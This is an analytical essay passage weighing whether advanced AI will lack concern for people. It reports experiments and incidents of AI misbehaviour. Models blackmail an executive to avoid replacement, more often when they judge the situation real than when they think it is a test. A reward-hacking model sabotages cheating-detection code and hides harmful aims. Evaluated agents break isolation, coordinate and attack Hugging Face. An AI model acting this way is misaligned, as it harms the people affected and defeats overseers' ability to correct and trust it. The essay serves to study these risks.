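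Suppose the critic rates lying at −5 because overseers have penalised the lies they caught. An undetected lie brings a reward of 2, and after each one the critic moves its rating a tenth of the way towards 2. After twelve undetected lies, the rating is above zero.

But a planner that uses the critic's ratings has little reason to tell the first of those lies, since the critic still gives lying a low rating. Byrnes recognises that an agent can avoid experiences that would change what it wants, as people do when they refuse an addictive drug. A loyal AI might protect its loyalty this way. It would have to become loyal first, though, and Byrnes expects that by then it will have learned that some lies earn reward.

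In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and that an AI trained with rewards need not end up pursuing reward itself. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent also came to value the keys, and when there were plenty of them, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

Byrnes accepts that an AI's desires need not match its reward function, and he notes in a footnote to his post on behaviorist rewards that his argument does not assume the AI wants reward. It might sincerely want to write a good scientific paper. Even then, an accomplice on the internet would be useful to it, and a desire to write papers does not include any concern for people. Turner's point therefore leaves room for training to produce a kind AI in a way its designers did not plan, but does not make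 this likely.

Some kinds of training may also make reward-seeking more likely. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning about means. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to suggest that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training becomes more varied. An agent that only stacks blocks can succeed by habit, but an agent with a thousand different tasks may do better by working out what will earn a high score on each one. In the model, reward-seeking can dominate if training is varied enough, even if it starts out very rare.

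### Reinforcing character as the AI learns

Developers could also keep training an AI to have a good character while it learns other things. One of Byrnes's readers put the chance that this would keep human-level AIs nice above 50 per cent, though he was less confident about ASI. Suppose the AI's original training counts as one unit and each century in the box adds another. After 99 centuries, the original training is only 1 per cent of the total. But if a tenth of the later training concerns character, character training stays close to 10 per cent of the total however long the box remains closed.

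The reader also thought that an AI might interpret new experiences in light of its existing values, as people do, and so reinforce them. It could check its own conduct against those values. If it achieved a smaller goal and noticed that this had led to a result it disliked, it could learn from that too.

Whether a tenth is enough depends on what the character training reinforces. If graders judge only the AI's visible behavior, Byrnes's argument about behaviorist rewards applies to them too, and a larger share of such training could make the AI better at appearing kind. Self-checking avoids that problem only if the AI already cares about the values it is checking. The reader's proposal therefore works best if the AI starts out with a good character, as he believes Anthropic's chatbot Claude roughly does. Byrnes's brain-like AI would lack that advantage, because it would never have learned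 to behave by imitating people.

Developers might use other AIs as graders, since they could check far more of an AI's work than people could. Byrnes grants that these graders might keep the AI from sliding very far towards deception, but he expects them to miss some of it. He also thinks that spot checks would work badly on an AI that learns continually. If the AI has spent six months building a company, a grader that checks one decision in a thousand may need most of what the AI learned in that time to judge whether the decision was honest. A grader that acquires that knowledge has also been learning continually, so its own values may have changed.

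## Do limits on knowledge and computing favour concern for others?

Human beings also learn under tight limits, and most of them care about other people. One of Byrnes's readers based an objection on this, while accepting that ruthless consequentialism works well for an agent without limits. The reader argued that evolution, with limited data and computing power, produced something more like human morality, presumably because that worked better. No real AI can escape such limits either, so the reader concluded that AI might become kind for the same reason.

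### What evolution selected and what people learn

Byrnes replies by distinguishing evolution from learning within a lifetime. Over many generations, evolution shaped the brain's learning algorithm, including its reward function. Each brain then uses that algorithm to learn. Suppose a boy shares his lunch with a friend, enjoys her smile, and becomes more likely to share again. Learning explains why he shares more often, but not why he enjoyed the smile. Byrnes attributes that enjoyment to an unusual reward function, supplied by evolution, that also leads people to feel pride and want to fit in. If his reward function counted only food, the boy would learn to share only when sharing brought him more food.

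AI developers usually write the reward function as part of the learning algorithm. Learning does not change that function, however limited the system's data or computing power, so Byrnes thinks we cannot rely on learning alone to produce kindness.

He also thinks that an AI could be highly capable without such a reward function. His evidence is that human sociopaths can be intelligent and competent. This fits the finding, described earlier, that poor planning in psychopathy is mainly associated with impulsiveness. Sociopaths grow up in societies that others built, so their success does not show that a population of sociopaths could have built one, although an ASI would also start with a society already in place.

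Another reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* thought the details of the brain's reward function might not matter. He argued that most people are good allies because our ancestors were under pressure to seem like good allies. He expected similar pressure to work on AI, even if it produced a different mechanism, and suggested that other equally capable AIs could judge whether an AI is a good ally. A third reader expected customers to help by refusing to buy AI agents that behave badly.

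Byrnes answers that evolution tried out reward functions blindly and kept those that worked, whereas developers do not normally choose them this way. That is a fair account, but developers do rewrite a reward function when they dislike the results, and they drop products that nobody buys. This is a weak form of selection, and it favours real concern over a good imitation only if developers and customers can tell the two apart.

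### Copying whatever works

Byrnes doubts that real concern has any advantage over a good imitation. He imagines two people, one with the usual human drives, such as the drive to fall in love, and one with a ruthless drive to have lots of grandchildren. He argues that if both are smart, the ruthless one will have more grandchildren. If devotion to a partner helps, she can notice this and act devoted, and she can ignore any ordinary desire that gets in the way. Byrnes calls this argument strategy-stealing.

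The obvious difficulty is that people did evolve to value love and curiosity for their own sake. Byrnes offers two explanations. The first is that evolution could not build a drive for grandchildren into the brain. A newborn has no concept of a grandchild, so genes would have to attach a reward to something the brain had not yet learned. The second is that people plan too poorly over the long term to be very effective ruthless agents. If ordinary affection leads to four grandchildren on average, a superb ruthless planner might have five, but one who often miscalculates might have three.

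Byrnes thinks neither explanation would apply to an ASI in training. He concludes that training would at best be neutral between ruthless scheming and sincere honesty, and would more likely favour scheming.

The reader who had proposed AI judges replied that evolution produced some sociopaths, so it could have produced many more. He also pointed out that people do have some desire for healthy children and grandchildren. Byrnes partly concedes the original objection with his point about planning. If humans plan too badly to profit from ruthlessness, an AI that plans no better might also achieve more with simple affections. But this does not explain where the AI would get those affections, and their advantage would shrink as its planning improved.

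Strategy-stealing also assumes that an agent's success depends only on its actions. Byrnes explicitly assumes that nobody can read the AI's mind. People can sometimes read one another's minds, which may have made sincerity advantageous.

### The advantage of blushing

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) points out that being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage when other people have to decide whether to trust you, even though a blush can give away a lie and embarrass the liar. Frank was interested in situations where people do better if they can commit themselves to actions that will later seem unattractive. In his model, people's tastes depend on how well those tastes help with such problems, and the tastes that emerge are very different from the ones economists usually assume.

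A trust game shows how this could work. The owner of a shop in a distant town needs a manager, but he won't be able to tell if she steals. If he hires nobody, he and the applicant both get 0. If he hires an honest manager, each gets 10. If he hires a thief, she gets 25 and he loses 15.

Half of the applicants are honest and half are thieves who act honest until they have the job. The owner interviews them all, and thieves sometimes give themselves away by blushing. He then hires from those who did not blush, provided that he expects to gain by it. If d is the chance that a thief gives herself away, a thief earns 25 × (1 − d) on average. The results are:

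| Chance that a thief gives herself away | Honest applicant earns | Thief earns |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 10 | 15 |
| 60% | 10 | 10 |
| 80% | 10 | 5 |

If the interview has a 20 per cent chance of turning away a thief, too many thieves get through for hiring to be worthwhile, so honest applicants earn nothing either. Hiring becomes worthwhile when the chance reaches a third. Thieves then earn more than honest applicants until it reaches 60 per cent, above which honest applicants earn more. If the interview also turns away one honest applicant in ten by mistake, that threshold rises to 64 per cent.

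Strategy-stealing fails in this game once detection is good enough. Suppose an applicant wants only money but decides to copy the honest managers completely and never steal. She still doesn't share their motives, which are what the owner tries to detect. If he can detect hers 80 per cent of the time, he will turn her away that often, and she will earn 2 on average instead of 10.

The more a thief could take, the more reliably the owner would have to detect theft for honesty to pay better. If a thief could take 1,000 instead of 25, the owner would have to detect more than 99 per cent of thieves. For 100,000, the owner would have to detect more than 99.99 per cent. An AI able to seize great power would face similarly large temptations, so checks good enough for shop managers might be far too weak for it.

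### Doubts about Frank's theory

Frank's theory depends on signals that are hard to fake. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, a review of his later book on the subject, questions whether emotions are hard to fake, since many psychopaths appear trustworthy. Perhaps people catch cheats often enough for a bad reputation to ruin the cheats' later chances, in which case reputation would matter more than emotional signals such as blushing.

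The difference matters for strategy-stealing. Reputation depends on actions, which a ruthless agent can copy. Suppose a manager earns 10 a year, and if she steals, she gets 25 once and loses her job. Honesty earns her more if she expects to stay for at least three more years. A manager who wants only money can work this out and behave perfectly until she learns that the shop is about to close, then steal.

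According to the same review, Frank shows that honest people and cheats can coexist indefinitely. Suppose the shop owner's interview detects 80 per cent of thieves but costs him 1. If a fraction m of applicants are thieves, interviewing saves him 0.8 × 15 × m = 12m on average, so it is worthwhile only if more than one applicant in twelve is a thief. When thieves are rarer than that, owners stop interviewing, and thieves earn 25 and multiply until interviewing is worthwhile again. Thieves then earn only 5, and their numbers decline. This could help explain why some sociopaths remain among people who mostly care about one another.

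*Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) makes a more technical criticism of Frank's theory, keeping its empirical core but drastically revising its game theory and psychology. A player in a prisoner's dilemma always does better by cheating, but a player in an assurance game does better by cooperating if the other player does too. The paper argues that emotions can serve as commitments in assurance games but not in prisoner's dilemmas, and that they help people to coordinate on which game to play. If the manager has a conscience, and guilt would reduce the value of stealing by 20, then stealing is worth only 5 to her and honesty is worth 10. She no longer has a temptation to resist, and the owner only needs to know this about her.

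Even if Frank is right, the emotions that commit us need not be kind. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* recalls that Frank began his book with some Hatfields massacring some McCoys in a feud between the two American families. The killers acted against their own interests. But a family known to take revenge whatever the consequences may suffer fewer attacks, so rage can be as useful a commitment as sympathy. An AI that learned to make itself predictable in this way might learn to carry out threats as well as keep promises.

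A manager who refuses on principle to steal, but does not care about the shop owner's welfare, would serve him just as well as one who cares about him. Being recognisably trustworthy earns money in the game, and concern for others is only one way to become trustworthy.

### Is pretending expensive?

The trust game also shows the importance of the earlier dispute over whether it is tiring to keep up two stories. Suppose pretending to be honest lowers a thief's payoff by 5, whether or not she gets the job. Honesty then gives a higher payoff once the owner detects 40 per cent of thieves, instead of 60 per cent. If pretending lowers her payoff by 15 or more, honesty gives at least as high a payoff even without detection.

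The reader who expected to lose his close friends if he only pretended to care about them added that the best way to signal deep commitment to a cult is to become a true believer. Byrnes thinks a sociopath would not find pretending tiring. He called the point about friendship "kinda circular", because losing deep friendships matters only to someone who wants them. But committed friends also lend money and help people through illness, so even someone with no interest in friendship could miss that help.

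The two also disagreed about whether overseers could keep up as AI improves. The reader accepted that we would be in trouble if AI became smarter while the checks stayed the same. But he expected the checks to improve too, and thought a more complicated world would make schemes harder to carry out. He compared this to courtship, in which women evolve to look harder for real commitment if male sociopaths trick and leave them, and men evolve signals that prove it. He did not believe such signals would be impossible to find.

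Byrnes doubts that experiments would help, because he expects an ASI to distinguish a staged situation from the real world. Neither man showed whether detection would keep up with deception. The comparison with courtship gives some reason for hope, but men and women are about equally intelligent, whereas an ASI would be far more intelligent than the people checking it.

One reader suggested that other AIs might recognise ruthless ones and refuse to deal with them, so that ruthless AIs did a lot of damage but never gained enough power to take over. Byrnes replied that he expects every ASI to be ruthless, which would leave no honest group to shut the others out. He added that ruthless AIs might still cooperate with their own copies if their goals were not about themselves. For example, two copies that want the world to contain more paperclips share a goal, but they would be rivals if each wanted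 to own the most.

The reader considered this a big "if". He also expected AIs to infer a good deal from observation about how other AIs make decisions, and Byrnes agreed that mind-reading could change the outcome. Even then, AIs might be trustworthy only towards those who could read them and had something to offer. Another participant in the thread feared that AIs that kept a just society among themselves but did not care about humans would soon give us the legal status of farm animals.

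### Rules for agents that make mistakes

Limits on knowledge and computing give an agent another reason to behave decently, even if nobody can see its motives. An agent that often miscalculates may do better by following a rule than by judging each case.

In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky argues that humans run on "corrupted hardware" because we evolved to believe sincerely that we would use power for the good of the tribe, and then to use it for ourselves. So he recommends that, for the good of the tribe, people refuse to take power by cheating, even if the tribe would gain from it.

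The rule makes sense if such beliefs are usually wrong. Suppose 100 people each feel certain that their tribe would benefit if they seized power. Ten are right and would each do the tribe 1 unit of good, while the other 90 would each do 1 unit of harm. If they all act on their certainty, the tribe loses 80 units overall, and if they all follow the rule, it loses nothing. But if 90 of them were right, the tribe would miss out on a net gain of 80 units when they all followed the rule.

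Yudkowsky therefore does not recommend the same rules for a society of AIs with accurate judgement. He says he would not be alarmed if a well-designed AI killed one person to save five, provided it had no better option and had allowed for the effects on people who heard about it. He thinks power tends to corrupt because of a specific biological adaptation, which would not appear in such an AI by itself. He also imagines minds with the opposite bias, which overestimate the harm they do to others. They would need a rule telling them to benefit themselves, because otherwise they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen.

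An AI might need some rules even if it did not seek power. An agent that searches many plans tends to choose one whose benefits it has overestimated (the optimiser's curse, discussed earlier), so a ban on drastic plans could protect it from its own errors. But the case for such a ban would weaken as the agent's estimates improved.

Rules also save computation. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) treats moral reasoning as planning with limited computation. An agent must decide how many people and relationships to represent separately (breadth) and how many steps ahead to follow the consequences (depth). In this model, a moral rule removes some actions from the search. If an agent has ten possible actions at each of five steps, it has 100,000 possible plans. If a rule excludes four of the ten actions at each step, only 6⁵ = 7,776 plans remain.

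One of their examples shows the danger of looking too few steps ahead. A moderator on a social network can sanction two extremists, or sanction them and also a user who connects them to two moderates. Sanctions reduce polarisation at first but cause resentment. Kanwal and colleagues score each choice by its effect on everyone's welfare, with scores closer to zero being better:

| How far ahead the moderator looks | Extremists only | Extremists and the connecting user |
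|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 steps | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator that looks only two steps ahead sanctions all three users and ends up about 0.32 worse off in the long run. A moderator that looks far enough ahead but treats the three users as a single group loses the same amount, because it must sanction all of them or none. A rule against sanctioning anyone who isn't an extremist would lead to the better choice without any forecast.

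In this model, the agent's objective already includes everyone's welfare. Limits on knowledge and computing affect how well the agent pursues that objective, but they do not create its concern for others. If its objective were to make paperclips instead, the agent would still benefit from rules that shortened its search, such as a rule against provoking the police.

Limits can even reduce the attention that a caring agent pays to others. Suppose an agent has 100 units of computation. It uses 1 unit to represent each person or relationship, and 1 more for each step ahead that it follows them. It can follow 10 of them for nine steps, or 50 for one step. To think carefully about a few people, it must leave others out. Kanwal and colleagues point out that neglect of distant people can come from limited resources instead of bad values.

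### From useful rules to real concern

An indifferent agent that follows a rule for its own benefit has a reason to drop the rule when the benefit ends. Suppose the delivery software could gain 2 points by lying on one occasion in ten, when nobody would find out, but would lose heavily by lying on the other nine. Lying only on the safe occasions would gain it an average of 0.2 points per occasion, before subtracting the analysis needed to identify them. On a slow machine, that analysis takes 0.5 points per occasion off its score, so the software does best by never lying. On a fast machine, the analysis takes off only 0.05 points, so the software does better by lying whenever it is safe. Software that gave the customer's welfare enough weight would stay honest on both machines.

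Limits can still lead to intrinsic concern indirectly. The essay *the unified theory of normative ethics* argues that agents who think faster will beat slower ones, as in a knife fight, so an agent with limited computing power benefits from quick substitutes for working out every consequence. Affection could be one such substitute. A mother who loves her son need not calculate how feeding him will affect the number of her descendants. She wants him to be well for his own sake, although evolution favoured such love because of its results.

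So the objection is partly right, since evolution may have given us real concern for others because we could not calculate well enough to do without it. But the concern had to be part of what the brain finds rewarding, and evolution shaped it to fit what helped our ancestors reproduce. That may be why parents usually care more about their own children than about strangers. For an AI to acquire concern in the same way, its developers would have to put it into the reward function. Byrnes is trying to design such a reward function but says the problem is unsolved.

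## What do current AI systems show?

Most AI systems that researchers can test today are large language models. Researchers can learn something about maximisation from experiments on how consistently a model chooses. They have studied concern by putting models in situations where harming someone would benefit the model.

### Do a language model's choices fit a utility function?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between possible states of the world. They compiled 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". A model saw two at a time and had to answer only "A" or "B" to say which it would prefer. They asked in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first. The 500 descriptions make 124,750 pairs, so they used a program to pick the pairs that looked most informative.

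Mazeika and colleagues then fitted utilities to the answers in a way that allows for inconsistency. Each outcome gets a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single number. Suppose the parrot's curve has a mean of 1, the property law's has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The difference between the two then has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time. They rated preferences as more coherent when these predictions matched the model's choices more closely.

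Larger models were more coherent. They chose more decisively, the fitted utilities predicted their choices better, and they had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had one in fewer than 1 per cent.

Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, even when the question didn't give the probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the American presidency in 2028 was close to the average utility of the individual Democratic candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

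Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models. This suggests that the utilities are more than a summary of the models' answers. But researchers would have to intervene on the internal activity, as in the earlier test for an internal search, to show that a model uses the utilities to choose.

When the models could answer freely, their choices matched their fitted utilities less closely. One question was which painting a model would save from a museum fire if it could save only one. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 per cent of the time. With many paintings to choose from, that is far better than chance, but a strict maximiser of those utilities would always name that option.

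### Choices that depend on the setting

Because the models had to answer "A" or "B", they could not show a preferential gap. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models that could also answer that they liked both options equally or that it depended. When asked to state their preferences, they gave one of these answers between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The models may have given some of these answers only because the question left out something important. Even so, the results suggest that forced choices make preferences look more complete than they are.

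The results changed little with translation into seven languages or with different phrasing and capitalisation. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) found much larger changes when a model faced the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The paper compared five models' utilities for 50 outcomes. The broad ordering across different subjects stayed the same, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

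These rates produced the most widely discussed finding in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If the first rate changed by a factor of 2.5, it would become 25 to one or four to one. The model would still favour Japanese lives, but we could not say how strongly without specifying what it was writing at the time.

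Trhlik and colleagues also had the models compare countries, for example on which has the more interesting culture. Of the 60 differences between settings they tested for each model, 33 were significant for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model, and 15 for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest. So greater capability did not make a model's choices more stable across settings. A utility function that took the setting into account could still fit these choices, but it would be little help in predicting what the model will choose in a new setting. The model may also be predicting what a Reddit user or a journalist would say rather than expressing a preference of its own.

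*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested coherence by making one option better. Suppose a model prefers a drug that cures an illness to one that only relieves it, and prefers the drug that relieves it to a new concert hall. It should then prefer the cure to the concert hall. If it chooses the hall instead, its preferences are circular.

Ajayi and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison only if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. They tested three sizes of GPT-5.4, with and without time to reason before answering:

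| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since a model fails if its scores dip even slightly once. Seven different scores in random order would have a 1 in 5,040 chance of passing, so the models are far from random. But the largest model was less coherent than the middle one, and time to reason helped more than size did.

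Fitted utilities also seem to be a poor guide to effort. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven newer models and predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from fitting, but it describes a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to improve models' performance by appealing to their preferences and found no reliable effect. Similarly, a person might rank holiday destinations consistently but refuse to work overtime to visit the best one.

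### Consistent and random errors

We can also look for a goal in the mistakes a model makes. If it is pursuing the wrong goal competently, it should go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore ran models many times on the same tasks and split their errors into a consistent part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance.

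One of their tasks was to repair software, and they recorded which automatic tests the repaired program passed. Suppose a model passes one particular test in a fraction p of its attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its average squared error is 1 − p. The consistent part is (1 − p)² and the random part is p(1 − p):

| How often the model passes | Error | Consistent part | Random part | Random share of error |
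|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Nine times in ten | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues call the random share "error-incoherence". They found that it rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts had a larger random share, although they were about as accurate on average.

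The link between longer reasoning and more varied answers might come from the questions instead of the models. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, anyone's answers would vary more with longer reasoning.

The results by model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, the random share of error on easy questions was smaller in larger models. On the hardest questions it tended to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their consistent errors shrank faster than their random ones. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over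 many steps.

In a summary for Anthropic's blog, Hägele and colleagues suggested that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagined an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the critic RobertM objects that the random share is a poor guide to danger. An AI that almost never fails could have a very high random share, as the last row of the table shows, and still be formidable. A rock is harmless, yet its random share is zero because it does the same thing every time. RobertM also thinks that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. Someone replying on behalf of the researchers accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that some of the writing overstated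 what the results imply for AI safety.

Random errors can also be easy to remove. Averaging several independent attempts divides the random part of a system's error by the number of attempts. For the model that passes half the time, averaging ten attempts would cut the random part from 0.25 to 0.025 and leave the consistent part at 0.25, so the random share of the error would fall from 50 to 9 per cent. Hägele and colleagues point out that such averaging is often impossible in the real world, where an AI cannot undo its actions and try again.

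Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objective in their tasks closely matched what people wanted. Where the two differ, they worry that errors from the wrong objective would come to dominate as models improve. The most important limit of their experiments for Byrnes's argument is that they do not test such a mismatch, as in his example of drugging a man to make him happy.

### Amodei's objection

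Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objected in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that pessimists about AI risk tacitly assume an AI must be obsessed with one narrow goal and pursue it in a "clean, consequentialist manner". He wrote that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex, for example in their work on personas, the characters a model can take on. He still regards power-seeking AI as a real risk, but he doesn't think it is inevitable.

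One way to defend Amodei's view is to distinguish two programming agents. The first looks for whatever would most increase the chance that the software gets written, and finds that taking over the world would help. The second has learned to do the kinds of things that produce good code. It may understand the argument for taking over the world but have no inclination to act on it. Human experts often work like the second agent, relying on trained judgement instead of calculating consequences. But nobody could have put people on the Moon without calculating consequences, and Amodei's critics reply that competition will favour whichever systems pursue outcomes most effectively.

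The shifts in preference between settings support Amodei's description of today's models. They are evidence against the view that these models always maximise one simple quantity, but much weaker evidence against the view that they are ruthless sociopaths. An agent can have a dozen shifting goals and give other people's welfare no weight in any of them. A man who snatches a handbag on impulse, for example, is not single-minded. Amodei's point would be relevant to whether models care about people if their personas include the concern that the people behind the training text had for one another. Experiments on harmful choices address that separate question more directly.

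### Blackmail in an invented company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues gave 16 models a goal and control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, a model read that the company was changing direction, which conflicted with its goal. It also read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

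The researchers varied the scenario to find out why. Some models used blackmail when they faced only the conflict of goals or only the threat of replacement, but the models behaved safely when they faced neither. So the blackmail depended on the models having something to gain, as we would expect if they chose it for its consequences.

Critics found the scenario artificial, and the researchers acknowledged much of the criticism. They had put the affair and the replacement close together in a small set of emails and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. A model trained on many thrillers might continue the familiar plot. The researchers also said they knew of no such case in real use. The rates therefore show what these models can do under pressure, but they don't measure how often the models would do it in an ordinary office.

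In one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 was instructed to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. This makes it harder to dismiss the blackmail as play-acting, because we would not expect a model that was only playing along with a story to blackmail so much more often when it took the story for real. However, what a model writes about its beliefs may not be accurate.

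The same figures show a weakness in sorting errors into consistent and random parts. Much of the difference between runs with blackmail and runs without it depended on whether the model thought the situation was real, but someone who pooled all the runs might put it down to chance. An AI that misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is watching could therefore look like a hot mess.

### What models learn from cheating

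In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied how training can produce bad behaviour. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as making a program stop early so the testing software records a success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those tricks worked.

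The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour also got worse in tests unrelated to those tasks. When MacDiarmid and colleagues asked it to help write software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs. In half of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned privately about harmful aims and then gave a harmless reply.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still cheated nearly every time, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Both versions rewarded the same tricks, so the rewards alone do not explain the other bad behaviour. One explanation is that the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with other kinds of wrongdoing, so when it learned to do something it understood as cheating, it also took on a cheat's other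 traits. On this explanation, telling the model that cheating was acceptable broke the association.

This partly supports Byrnes's worry about reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, since training that rewarded success by any means made a model more treacherous. But if the explanation is right, the model became treacherous by imitating people as well as by seeking reward. A system that had never learned from human text would lack that association, which could help or hurt.

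The setting was artificial here too. MacDiarmid and colleagues chose tasks they knew a model could cheat on and taught it the tricks beforehand. The sabotage took place in a staged test. The experiment shows that the effect can happen, but the 12 per cent is not an estimate of how often ordinary training would cause it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents did serious harm to a real company. While OpenAI was evaluating how well its agents could hack, a large number of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.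 According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

The attack is good evidence that current systems can pursue a goal over many steps and past obstacles their developers had set. The agents may have sought information about how the scorer works because it would help them get a high score. The attack is weaker evidence that they were maximising. If the answers were within reach, an agent that cared only about its score would have had good reason to take them.

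The attack is much weaker evidence about indifference. An agent that did not care about anyone's welfare would have broken in if it expected that to help. But an agent with some concern for people might have done the same if it believed that Hugging Face was part of the exercise, or that looking at a scorer would hurt nobody. We also can't conclude that the roughly 500 agents that stayed out had scruples unless we know that they had the chance to join and why they did not.

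### Telling indifference from misunderstanding

When an AI harms someone, it may have blundered, it may not have understood the harm, or it may not have cared. If it blundered, it should do less harm as its skill improves. If it misunderstood, a clear explanation should stop it. If it is indifferent, neither more skill nor an explanation will help unless harming people stops serving its goal.

Most of the errors that Hägele and colleagues measured are wrong answers to exam questions and failed software repairs, which are failures of skill that didn't affect anyone's welfare. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted do involve welfare. They are slight evidence against complete indifference, since GPT-4o gave human lives some value, though it valued them unequally. But these utilities are based on answers to a questionnaire, and the studies of psychopathy suggest that such answers reveal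 little about concern for others.

The blackmail experiment goes furthest towards ruling out blunders and misunderstanding. The models found the compromising fact, saw how they could use it and wrote a suitable threat. Some wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead. When the researchers explicitly told the models not to do such things, blackmail became less common but did not stop. So a misunderstanding of what the company allowed may explain some of the blackmail, but not all of it.

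But this does not show that the models had no concern for the executive. Suppose that avoiding replacement is worth 10 to a model, that blackmail would reduce the executive's welfare by 30, and that the model expects no punishment. It will blackmail him if the weight it gives his welfare (λ) is below a third, so a λ of 0.3 would produce the same threat as a λ of zero. The model might also care about him but make the threat because it is continuing a familiar story in which a machine turns on its owner.

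Varying only the harm, as in the earlier test with lies, could help distinguish a model with little concern for the executive from one with none. Researchers could write seven versions of the scenario, as Ajayi and colleagues did for preferences, with the threat doing more harm to the executive in each successive version. With the numbers above, a model with a λ of 0.3 would stop blackmailing once the harm exceeded about 33, while an indifferent model would never stop. If a model's rate of blackmail stayed near 96 per cent as the harm grew from embarrassment to suicide, indifference would be by far the best explanation. None of the results described here includes such a comparison, so none cleanly separates little concern from none.

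### What would count against Byrnes

Byrnes's case in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* concerns "brain-like" AI, the danger he works on, and does not rest on language models, which he considers a very different kind of system. He says that expecting the two to behave alike because both are AI is like expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because both are animals. One reader complained that this amounts to worrying about something made up.

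If he is right, a good deal of evidence, such as the friendliness of chatbots, does not count against the theory. But he also cannot use the blackmail experiment to support it. If language models behave well because they imitate people who are not ruthless, their bad behaviour may also come from imitating people.

Another reader asked whether Byrnes would change his mind if models stayed decent even when reinforcement learning dominated their training. He replied that the amount of computing spent on it would not settle the matter, because a small amount of learning from human text could still have a large influence. He listed three results that would trouble him to different degrees:

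- He would "definitely" feel confused if a company skipped the learning from human text altogether, trained a model only by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and got one that was not psychopathic.
- He would "probably" feel confused if a company did so much reinforcement learning that the model's written reasoning no longer resembled any language, and it was still not psychopathic.
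- He would "maybe" feel confused if models began to produce results that were astronomically unlikely before reinforcement learning, with a chance of something like 10⁻¹⁰⁰ however cleverly one sampled their answers.

The third result would show that a model's skill came from reinforcement learning rather than imitation. Before that training, the model would not have found such answers in any feasible number of attempts.

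Byrnes added that feeling confused would not necessarily change his mind, because he might find an explanation that saved his view. He thought he could probably make a firmer prediction with more time. For now, we can use the list to decide where to look for evidence, but he has not committed to giving up the theory if we find it.
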